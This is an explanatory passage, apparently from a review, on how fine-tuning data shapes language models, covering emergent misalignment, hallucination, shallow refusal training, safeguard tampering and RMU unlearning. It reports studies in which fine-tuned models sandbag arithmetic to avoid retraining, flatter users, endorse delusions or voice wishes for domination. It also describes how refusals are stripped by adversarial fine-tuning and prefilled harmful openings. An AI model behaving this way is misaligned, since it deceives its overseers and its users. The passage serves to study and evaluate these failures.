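Mixing good data with the flawed data was much less effective than adding it afterwards. With 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat, GPT-4o passed the plain test but gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when the prompt included the formatting instruction. The good examples had taught the model when to give misaligned answers, so a test without that instruction would have missed the problem.

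### Harmless answers that the model takes to be false

Fine-tuning on wrong answers can cause misalignment even when the errors, unlike security flaws or bad medical advice, are harmless in themselves. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on wrong answers to questions about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports, sorted into five levels by how wrong they were. When the training questions were mathematical, misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% with the mildest errors to over 60% with the worst, while the model lost little general ability.

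The researchers attribute this to a conflict inside the model. After training, it wrote false answers but still gave the true ones a higher probability in multiple-choice questions. To test this explanation, they chose 12 recent events about which the model strongly favoured the truth, and trained a separate copy to assert a false version of each. The more strongly a copy's internal activity still marked the true version as true, the more misaligned the copy became (a correlation of 0.96, excluding one outlier). When the training answers described a coherent world in which the false version had happened, the copies accepted it more fully, and in 11 of 12 cases they were less misaligned.

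Wang's team had found that subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, which seems to contradict this. But the two studies used different material, and Wang's grader counted absurd answers as incoherent rather than misaligned. Models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd answers, so the grader may have understated their misalignment.

### Correct facts that the model did not know

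The experiment with 100 news events showed that fine-tuning can add facts to a model. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured how this affects the facts the model already had. A hallucination is an invented answer that a model states as fact.

The researchers tested Google's base model PaLM 2-S on short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded a company. Before fine-tuning, they asked the model each question ten times, each time with a different set of sample questions. They recorded its most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones each time, which gave 170 answers per question. They used these answers to sort the facts into four categories, then fine-tuned a separate model on the same number of examples from each category. The last two columns of the table show each model's accuracy on the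 same test of other facts, at the best stopping point and after 50 passes over the data.

| Category | Base model's answers | Share of facts | Accuracy at best point | Accuracy after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most probable answer always right | 24% | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Maybe known | Most probable answer sometimes right | 23% | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Weakly known | Only random answers ever right | 17% | 39.2% | 35.4% |
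| Unknown | Never right | 36% | 37.5% | 25.8% |

Although all the training answers were correct, prolonged training on facts the model didn't know lowered its accuracy on highly known facts from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes through the data.

In their main experiment, Gekhman and colleagues varied the share of unknown facts in a set of fixed size. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and its test accuracy followed a simple formula:

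$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here |D| is the number of training examples, and each N is the number of examples of that type that the model has learned so far. If half of the examples are unknown, learning all of them should lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points. Measured accuracy also fell by 4.2 points, from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% at the end of training. Stopping early avoided most of the harm because the model had not yet learned many of the unknown facts.

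Training the model on facts it did not know about where places are located also made it worse at other kinds of questions, such as who founded a company. The researchers conclude that the model learns a general behaviour of producing an answer whether or not it has any basis for one.

If that is right, changing what the examples teach the model to do should help. In a training set where the model did not know half the facts, the researchers replaced the unknown answers with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, and further training did not lower that accuracy. As a share of all questions, correct answers fell from 43% to about 36%, but wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%.

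These experiments used one model and one-line answers. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, confirmed the main result with Qwen and Llama models of up to 32 billion parameters. They invented people, each with a birth year, death year, university and field of study, and taught the models some of these facts in extra pretraining, so they controlled which facts the models knew. When they fine-tuned on only unknown facts for one attribute, such as field of study, accuracy on known facts about that attribute fell by more than half, and accuracy on other attributes also fell.

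They also revised the explanation, finding that a type of fact wholly new to the model matters more than the overall share of new facts. When the set kept some known facts of the same type, accuracy fell slowly until unknown facts dominated, but without them even a few unknown facts did serious damage. Training on unknown facts weakened the model's attention to the person's name, so its answers depended more on the surrounding words. Adding a small number of known facts late in training restored much of this attention and reduced the invented answers.

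### Training a model to comply with everything

Evaluators use helpful-only models to find out what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, an August 2026 study from the MATS and Anthropic Fellows programmes, examined what else changes when developers make a model helpful-only. The study tested five existing helpful-only models, built from Claude and Qwen. One Qwen version sometimes said it wished for world domination. A version of Claude Sonnet 4 occasionally said it wished for fewer restrictions so that it could help users better. Most of the five went along with users' delusions, and most still helped with harmful requests when instructed to refuse.

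The developers of those models had not published their training methods, so the researchers fine-tuned three models of their own to comply with harmful requests, including some mathematics data to preserve general ability. Many of the same problems appeared. The models were somewhat misaligned, flattered users and often expressed regret about their answers when asked. As a control, the researchers replaced the compliance examples with the same amount of harmless data. The severe misalignment did not appear, which indicates that fine-tuning itself was not the cause.

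The researchers then wrote a constitution, a description of how a helpful-only model should behave. They added questions and answers about this character to the training data, and for some models they also added synthetic documents based on the constitution. The resulting models still complied with nearly all requests, but they were less misaligned, rarely expressed regret and followed instructions to refuse more often. So compliance does not necessarily cause the other traits.

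The repair was incomplete, as the models still agreed with users' delusions even though some of the training aimed to prevent this. Those trained on the synthetic documents were also more likely to sandbag, or deliberately do badly, on arithmetic when a good score might lead to retraining. Some did this even when their instructions included no goal, after inventing one in their reasoning. Sandbagging matters to evaluators because they need a helpful-only model to show its full ability.

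### What a reviewer would catch

The answers in Betley's data were bad, and the model became more like someone who would give them. The answers in Gekhman's data were true, but the model had no basis for them and learned to answer without one. The compliance examples worked as their developers intended, but did not specify what sort of assistant would comply. The fixes all give the model a different reason for its answers: a teaching request, permission to say "I don't know", or a description of a character. None removed the side effects completely.

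The evidence varies in strength. Many teams have reproduced emergent misalignment, though its size depends heavily on the model and the test questions. Gekhman's result has the tightest controls and a successful follow-up. The work on helpful-only training is the newest, and its central comparison uses three models.

The table shows what someone would notice by reading the examples one at a time.

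| Flaw | Visible in a single example? | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice or insecure code | Yes, to someone who knows the subject | Expert review |
| Harmless wrong answers | Yes, to someone who checks the facts | Fact-checking |
| True facts the model doesn't know | No | Questions to the base model before training |
| A type of fact wholly new to the model | No | The same questions, with results counted by type |
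| Compliance without a described character | No | Tests of unrelated traits after training |

Automatic filters are a poor substitute for a human fact-checker. In the single-fact experiments, a safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact set and a GPT-4o judge flagged at most 1.2%, though both flagged at least 76% of openly harmful medical and financial advice. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues warn that a true update may look false to a model trained before the event. If so, a fact-checker would approve an example that has the same effect as a false one. However, they tested only false updates.

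Sinister content can also seem more dangerous to a reviewer than it is. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) traced the misaligned characters in four open models to web pages about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those pages did not reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers based on them did. A reviewer who removed the sinister stories but kept polite, well-formatted bad advice would have left the more dangerous material in the dataset.

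Reading the training examples can suggest what to test, even when the flaw is not visible in them. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe dishes without fish. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user mentioned being bored on a road trip. A tester who had not read the recipes would be unlikely to try the fishing question.

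## What refusal training changes inside a model

Refusal examples may teach a model less than developers intend, unlike the flawed fine-tuning sets, which taught more. A model may learn to decline questions about dangerous pathogens without losing any of the information, and nothing in how developers train refusals gives reason to expect otherwise.

### From example refusals to preferences

Refusal training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect harmful requests, pair each with a response that declines, and mix these pairs with many more ordinary requests and helpful answers. The usual next-token loss on the response makes "I can't help with that" more probable after a harmful request. The harmful answer does not appear in the example, so the loss does not act on it directly.

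Preference training comes next, using pairs of responses to the same request, one marked as better than the other. The better response is normally a refusal if the request is harmful, but a helpful answer if the request only sounds alarming, such as how to kill a computer process. Without pairs of the second kind, a model could do well by refusing everything.

In the older form of preference training, developers first train a separate reward model to predict which response people will prefer. They then use reinforcement learning to make the language model write responses with a high predicted reward r, minus a penalty for moving away from the model they started with:

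$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here x is the request, y a response, π_θ the model in training and π_ref a frozen copy of it from before this stage. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two models' probabilities are, and β sets the size of the penalty. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is reliable only for responses like those it was trained on, and a model that drifts too far from π_ref may give the same few responses to every request.

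### What the DPO loss rewards

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can pursue the same objective without a reward model or reinforcement learning. They start from how much a response has gained since this stage of training began:

$$g(y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The ratio compares the response's probability now with its probability in the frozen copy. If y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one, the DPO loss is

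$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(g(y_w) - g(y_l)\big)\big]$$

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The loss falls as the preferred response gains on the rejected one.

Suppose the frozen copy gives a refusal a probability of 0.001 and a harmful answer 0.01, and β is 0.1. Before training, both gains are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the refusal 100 times as likely and leaves the harmful answer at 0.01, the loss drops to 0.49. It drops to the same value if the refusal becomes ten times as likely and the harmful answer ten times less likely. The loss depends only on how much the refusal gains relative to the harmful answer, so training can reduce it without making the harmful answer less likely.

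The ideal solution to the objective shows more exactly what stays in place. It is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The trained model is the old one with each response reweighted by its reward. With β at 0.1 and a reward gap of 1, a harmful answer becomes about 22,000 times less likely relative to a refusal. But take two harmful answers with the same reward, one accurate and one full of mistakes. The factor e^(r/β) is the same for both, so if the old model considered the accurate one 50 times as likely, the new one does too. The preference for the accurate answer is the model's knowledge, and the ideal solution keeps it.

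The pressure on each pair also fades. The size of each update is proportional to

$$\sigma\big(g(y_l) - g(y_w)\big)$$

which starts at 0.5 and is down to 0.01 once the preferred response leads by 4.6. A model that reliably ranks refusals first has almost nothing left to learn from the pair.

By design, no part of the loss rewards forgetting. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know about it, but should not assert it in half of its answers. They describe the task as selecting desired behaviour from a model's much wider knowledge and abilities. Updates that favour refusals might still damage the knowledge by accident, and finding out whether they do requires looking inside trained models.

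### A wrapper around an old ability

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) worked with small models whose abilities they could define exactly. In one experiment, a model learned in pretraining to count letters in a string, mostly the letter a. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count b, using strings in which b always appeared exactly one more time than a. The model could get every answer right by counting a as before and adding one.

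The model seems to have done roughly that. It failed on strings where the two counts were unrelated, and a simple classifier could still read the number of a's from its internal activity. When the researchers removed 5 to 15 neurons, the small units that make up each layer, the model went back to counting a's. They called the thin addition a wrapper and argued that fine-tuning usually adds something like it on top of abilities that remain intact. But with larger updates and no shortcut in the data, fine-tuning did change the underlying computation.

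A second experiment was closer to refusal training. The researchers pretrained small language models to write children's stories with features such as foreshadowing or a plot twist, then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. Finally, they trained these models to write twists again and gave the same training to a control model whose pretraining data had contained no twists. The table shows results for one of the versions in which the suppression looked complete.

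| Share of stories with a twist | At the start | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned twists, then learned to avoid them | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| No twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Both models wrote twists at the same rate when retraining began, but the rate rose much faster in the one that had once been able to write them. This suggests that the ability had been masked rather than removed. The numbers are rough. Nearly all the percentages in the experiment are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests samples of about 16 stories, and some of the other versions were still writing twists in at least half of their stories when retraining began.

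### Toxic language after preference training

Jain's team used ordinary fine-tuning on artificial tasks. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied DPO in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They used GPT-2 Medium, a small, old OpenAI model, and about 6,000 pairs of toxic and inoffensive sentences.

A layer of such a model contains thousands of neurons, and each neuron i has two lists of numbers, a key k_i and a value v_i. If x is the model's internal state at that point, the neurons together add

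$$\sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = \phi(k_i \cdot x)$$

where φ is a fixed function that keeps m_i near zero unless the state matches the key. The value then makes certain words more likely. Lee and colleagues found neurons whose values promoted swearing and insults.

DPO cut the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208, but the toxic neurons remained and their values were practically unchanged. Every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its version before DPO, where 1 means that the two point in the same direction. Many tiny changes in earlier layers had shifted the model's internal state slightly, so that it activated the toxic neurons less often. The researchers describe this as bypassing the toxic regions. When they altered seven of the toxic neurons to respond more readily, the score rose back to 0.458.

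Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found this account too simple. They repeated the analysis on GPT-2 and three larger models, and found that weaker activation of toxic neurons explained only 2.5% to 24% of the drop in toxicity, depending on the model. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons, about half of which moved the model away from toxicity and half toward it. The weights again barely changed, so the result revises the explanation of how DPO avoids toxic language, but not the finding that the model can still produce it.

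Toxicity is an imperfect stand-in for dangerous knowledge because swearing is a way of speaking, not a set of facts like a recipe. The similarity of the weights before and after training also proves little on its own, since teaching a model a new fact can take a very small change too. It is more telling that changing seven neurons completely undid the training.

Lee and colleagues suspect that DPO's changes were so small and so widely spread because DPO penalizes the model for moving away from the original. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty, and they suspect this is why it produced the local wrappers that Jain's team found. They did not test this explanation.

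### The first few words

Lin's team found in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* that tuned and base models differ most at the start of a response. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) examined what this means for refusals. They tested models on 330 harmful requests in 11 categories and had GPT-4 judge the responses.

The chat version of Llama-2 7B began 96% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize". To test how much these openings affect the rest of a response, researchers began the base model's response with one and let the model continue. The base model had no refusal training.

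| Share of harmful responses | Llama-2 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| Base model, starting from "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Chat version | 0% | 2.1% |

Starting a base model's responses with a five-word apology made the model about as safe as the finished product. Base models learn in pretraining that text which opens by apologising for not doing something rarely goes on to do it.

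The first row also shows that nearly a third of base Llama-2's responses were not harmful, even without refusal training. Some were probably nonsense or off topic. But base models do sometimes refuse, because people decline requests in ordinary web text and more recent pretraining data contains chatbot replies. Refusal training therefore strengthens a tendency that is already partly present, and a base model's responses do not fully reveal the knowledge it contains.

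To find where the chat model differs from the base model, Qi and colleagues took harmful answers and compared the two models' predictions at each position, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_t = \sum_v \pi_{\text{chat}}(v)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{chat}}(v)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v)}$$

The sum runs over every token v that could come next at position t. If the chat model gives the opening of a refusal a probability of 96% and the base model gives it 10%, the divergence is about 2. If both models assign the same probabilities, the divergence is zero. For Llama-2 and Gemma, the divergence was high over the first few tokens and much lower afterwards.

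The researchers attribute this to a shortcut. The probability of a harmful answer h is the probability of its first token times the probability of everything after it:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Making the first factor a thousand times smaller makes the whole answer a thousand times less likely, even if the second factor stays the same. Normal training gives little reason to change the second factor. People who write example refusals do not start with half of a harmful answer, and in reinforcement learning a model that always opens with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful continuation for the reward to penalise. As a result, the chat models' rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50% once an answer had got past its opening words without a refusal.

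Their main remedy was to supply the missing examples, 256 in which the response begins with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, then breaks off and refuses. They trained the Llama-2 chat model on these together with ordinary requests. When a response already contained 40 tokens of harmful text, the original model went on to produce more in 57% of cases and the retrained one in 4.5%. Against prompts that a search program had optimised to defeat refusals, the share of harmful responses fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. General helpfulness fell only slightly, with the model's win rate against DaVinci003, the older OpenAI model from the LIMA comparisons, dropping from 51.8% to 49.5%.

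How far into a response refusal training has an effect therefore depends on how developers do the training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that preference training with the examples in a planned order suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as standard DPO. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of a response, where the effect of ordinary refusal training has usually faded, average suppression was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO. Both methods still mask harmful text, by making it less likely further into a response. Qi's retrained model, for instance, remained vulnerable to adversarial fine-tuning, in which evaluators stress-test a safeguard by training the model to undo it.

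### Recognising harm and refusing

Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a model's refusals depend largely on a single, simple signal in its internal activity, according to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages. But in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues found that each of 11 kinds of refusal had its own signal. These kinds included declining to help with a crime, declining because a question is incomplete, and declining because a chatbot has no body. The similarity between two signals was typically 0.4 to 0.6 on a scale where 1 means identical, and a few pairs were almost unrelated.

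Yet strengthening any of these signals had nearly the same effect: the model refused more of everything, including harmless requests. The style of refusal varied, from citing a policy to asking for missing details. Suppressing the safety signal largely eliminated refusals on safety grounds, but the model still turned down about 30–50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities. Refusal seems to involve a shared mechanism, with separate parts for different reasons to refuse.

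*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) likewise found that "I don't know" and "I won't help" share their main signal, which makes it harder to tell from that signal alone whether a model is withholding an answer or lacks one. Findings from safety refusals carried over to admissions of ignorance better than the other way round.

Refusing a request is also distinct from recognising that it is harmful. *Minionese* describes a 2025 experiment in which Zhao and colleagues found the two in different places inside a model, and in which the model could still register a request as harmful while complying with it. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports the same split in a multilingual model. The middle layers detected harm in much the same way in English and several Indian languages. A nearly unrelated change in the late layers produced the refusal,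 and did so unevenly across the languages. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal recognition of harm becomes clearer as a harmful answer gets longer, even though its tendency to refuse has faded by then.

These studies fit the idea that refusal is a late step that acts on what the model already understands. A model needs some knowledge of nerve agents to recognise a request for one, so training it to refuse accurately may depend on keeping part of that knowledge.

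### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

If refusal training makes only a small change to a model, unrelated training should be able to weaken it. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama-2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on popular datasets of ordinary, harmless requests, and both models became more likely to answer harmful ones. The effect was smaller than with harmful training data, but a company customising a chatbot could cause it without noticing.

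The 2024 study by Qi and colleagues gives figures for three everyday tasks.

| Fine-tuning task | Harmful responses, Llama-2 7B Chat | Harmful responses, Gemma 1.1 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Summarising conversations | 23.4% | 2.0% |
| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 2.8% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.9% |

Two of the tasks badly weakened Llama-2's refusals but hardly affected Gemma's. Refusals can be fragile, but how fragile depends on the model and the data, so the Llama-2 figures don't apply to every model.

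The content of the training data matters more to the question of masking than the size of the effect. A set of database queries contains no instructions for breaking into a house. If a model gives such instructions after training on it, they must have come from knowledge already in the model. One weakness is that GPT-4 judged whether each response was harmful, and a response can comply with a request but be factually wrong.

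The same researchers also tried a fine-tuning loss that strongly resists changes to the first five tokens of a response. After adversarial fine-tuning, Llama-2 gave harmful responses 4.6% of the time with this loss, compared with 88.9% without it, and the model still learned the everyday tasks about as well. But the protection works only if whoever trains the model uses this loss. A company that fine-tunes models for customers can require it, but nobody can enforce it on a model that people download and train themselves.

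### Models with and without their safeguards

Evaluators who want to know what a refusal hides need to measure knowledge as well as willingness. FAR.AI, a research organisation that works on AI safety, built a set of tools for this. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, define a model's effective dangerous capability as

$$E = \text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance}$$

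Accuracy is the model's score on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is a proxy for dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Compliance is how often the model answers a separate set of openly dangerous questions. The safety gap is E without the safeguards minus E with them.

Suppose removing the safeguards raises compliance from 5% to 95% and does not affect accuracy. If we score a model by multiplying compliance by accuracy, a small model that gets 30% of the test right goes from 0.015 to 0.285, an increase of 0.27. A large model that gets 70% right goes from 0.035 to 0.665, an increase of 0.63. The two models look almost equally safe before the safeguards are removed.

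The researchers measured the gap in Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models with between half a billion and 405 billion weights, and found that it widens with size. Masking would produce this pattern because larger models know more, so refusal training that hides most of their knowledge hides a larger amount. If refusal training removed the knowledge, accuracy would be low both before and after, and the gap would stay small.

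E is a crude measure of real danger. Each WMDP question has four options, so a model that guessed every time would score 25% and show a gap of 0.225 in the example above. Choosing the right option is also easier than giving someone working instructions. Dombrowski's team would have preferred realistic questions with expert answers, but knew of no such test and warned that publishing one could be dangerous. They also found no evidence in public reports that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their open models with the safeguards removed, though some developers have since run such tests.

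In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the safeguards of 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, with 40 settings for each. They scored the models' responses to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for compliance, specificity and persuasiveness. They counted a result only if the altered model kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Every model, including five that other teams had hardened against tampering, scored above 0.74 in at least one case.

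The limit on lost ability matters because, without it, some altered models complied with every request but were too damaged to be of much use. With the limit, the result shows that tampering can remove refusals while leaving general ability nearly intact. The figure is a worst case, the highest of about 360 attempts per model, so it describes what a determined person could achieve rather than what usually happens. The score also does not measure whether answers are correct.

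It is unclear whether post-training makes a model easier or harder to tamper with. Hossain and colleagues found that tamper resistance differed between base models and their post-trained versions, but in opposite directions for Llama-3 and Qwen3. They also cite a review of tamper-resistance research, which found that developers often report that their new defences withstand thousands of training steps, while independent testers have confirmed several hundred at most.

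### Models that know what they deny

Researchers who study models' hidden knowledge of weapons cannot publish much of what they find. Political censorship is safer to study because the facts are public and anyone can check them. Chinese developers train their models to avoid subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs, and many of these models have open weights.

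Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions on such subjects, ten times each. They compared the responses with over 1,500 facts collected from an uncensored model and checked with another. The Qwen models often refused, changed the subject or stated falsehoods. But they occasionally answered the same questions correctly, which a model without the knowledge would be very unlikely to do.

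Two other results support this. A censored model, when asked, could judge whether its own earlier responses were false almost as accurately as an uncensored model. After fine-tuning on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects, the models also gave more truthful answers about the censored ones. As with the database queries, the training data did not contain the facts in those answers. The most effective methods for getting truthful answers also worked on larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion weights.

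No method eliminated all the false answers. Some knowledge may have stayed hidden, or the models may never have had it, since a developer that censors its model's answers may also have censored some of the pretraining text. The researchers had also favoured questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully over ones they always refused, so the share of correct answers is a poor guide to censored subjects in general.

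An audit of DeepSeek, *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), found signs of suppression within single responses. DeepSeek's reasoning models write out their thoughts before giving a final answer, and the two differed most when a prompt was politically sensitive, especially if it mentioned the Chinese government or called for collective action. The final answers still seemed to address the prompt, so a user who read only those could easily miss that something had been left out.

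### What refusals still prevent

Masking is quite effective against people who simply type in a request. In the test with 330 harmful requests, the base models gave harmful responses to most and the chat versions to almost none. Most users of a company's chatbot cannot change its weights, and the company can withdraw access from anyone who keeps trying to get harmful responses, so masking knowledge works almost as well against these users as removing it would.

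When a model's weights are open, the protection from refusal training depends on what other people do. A casual user may lack the skill or patience to alter the model, but one person can do it and publish the result. This can also happen by accident. Dombrowski and colleagues describe a developer who fine-tunes an open model for some ordinary purpose, weakens its refusals without realising, and then puts it online.

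## Trying to erase knowledge after training

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in a model's weights, where further training can make it accessible again. Unlearning is training meant to erase that knowledge from a finished model. It takes far less compute than pretraining again on cleaner text, and if it worked, removing the model's refusals would not expose dangerous knowledge.

The best-known method for erasing knowledge of dangerous subjects is RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning). *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents both RMU and the multiple-choice test WMDP.

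### How RMU scrambles a subject

Each layer of a model turns every token into a long list of numbers, the internal state, and passes it to the next layer. RMU fine-tunes the model so that one chosen layer produces a useless state for text on the unwanted subject and its usual state for other text. It does this with two losses, one for each kind of text:

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\Big[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x} \lVert M(t) - c\,u \rVert^2\Big]$$

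$$L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\Big[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x} \lVert M(t) - M_0(t) \rVert^2\Big]$$

$$L = L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{retain}}$$

M(t) is the chosen layer's state for token t in the model being trained, and M₀(t) is the state in a frozen copy of the original. The vector u is a random direction picked once at the start, and c sets its length. The weight α sets how much preserving the original states on other text counts in training.

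Suppose the state had only two numbers, and the original model represented one virus as (3, −1) and another as (−2, 4). If c·u is (6, 8), the forget loss is (3 − 6)² + (−1 − 8)² = 90 for the first virus and 80 for the second. Training can reduce both losses to zero by moving both states to (6, 8). The later layers then receive the same numbers for both viruses and cannot distinguish them.

For biology, the text to forget was research papers that the WMDP question writers had drawn on. For cybersecurity, it came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The text to retain was Wikipedia articles. RMU changed the weights of only three layers. The team did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability.

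| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi 34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% | 8.30 → 8.17 |

RMU brought the WMDP scores close to 25%, the score expected from random guessing, and lowered MMLU scores by at most two points. Three older methods did much worse on Zephyr. One of them, SCRUB, left the biology score at 43.8% and cut the MT-Bench conversation score from 7.33 to 1.43.

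MMLU averages many subjects, so a small overall loss can hide a large loss in a few of them. Accuracy on college biology and college computer science changed little, but it fell sharply on introductory virology and computer security, which vaccine researchers and network defenders need. Li and colleagues suggest that a company could offer the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved researchers, which is possible only while the company controls the weights.

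### What a WMDP score measures

WMDP has 3,668 questions and cost over $200,000 to develop. Publishing questions about the most dangerous facts would spread those facts, so its expert writers asked about related knowledge, such as earlier steps in the same research or single components of a cyberweapon. They withheld 122 biology questions that they considered too sensitive to release. Zephyr's accuracy was similar on the private and public sets, both before and after RMU, which is good evidence that the public questions are a reasonable proxy for more sensitive facts.

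The questions do less well at separating knowledge from test-taking skill. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the biology part, so some of Zephyr's original 63.7% may reflect patterns in the answers rather than knowledge of biology. To limit such shortcuts, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used a more robust subset of 868 of the 1,273 biology questions.

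The shortcut also changes what a low score means. Someone who knew no biology but noticed the lengths of the answers would easily beat all three unlearned models. The models' scores of 31–34% suggest that RMU has stopped them from processing such questions properly, rather than returned them to the state of a model that never studied the subject.

Even a perfect test of facts would be a poor measure of what a person could do with them. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could search the internet, and half could also use the leading chatbots of mid-2025 with their safety classifiers switched off. Such models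 were already outscoring experts on written biology tests.

Only 4 of the 77 people with chatbots completed the three central tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without. The chatbot group still did better on 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

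Because only nine people finished in total, the trial could not rule out a moderate effect. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that the success rate for a typical task rose by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Newer language models are also much stronger than those in the trial. The result still shows that high scores on written tests need not translate into success in the lab. For the same reason, a fall in the WMDP score from 64% to 31% does not measure how much safer a model has become.

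### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Li and colleagues ran two tests of whether RMU had only masked the knowledge. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the right answer from the model's internal state, and it did only slightly better than guessing. They also ran a program that searches for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. It extracted the answer from the original Yi model in under 50 steps, while the unlearned version was still producing gibberish after 2,500. But they tried this search on only one prompt for each subject.

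The paper takes the failed probes as a sign that RMU does more than superficially hide knowledge. It also concedes that RMU, which changes only three layers, "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". The second reading fits the method better, because a probe can find only what is in the internal state, and RMU deliberately scrambles that state. A probe would miss knowledge stored in the weights of later layers, which RMU doesn't change.

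Relearning speed is a more direct test, but it requires comparison with a model that was never taught the facts, which evaluators rarely have. Retraining a model on the erased facts may also teach them again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid both problems by retraining the model on some of the erased facts and testing it on others.

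They begin with a strict definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the original weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. Unlearning has removed the answer only if

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Put simply, the unlearned weights should be no different from what they would have been if the answer had been different. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If a model has truly lost this fact, nothing in its weights should favour 1948 over 1949.

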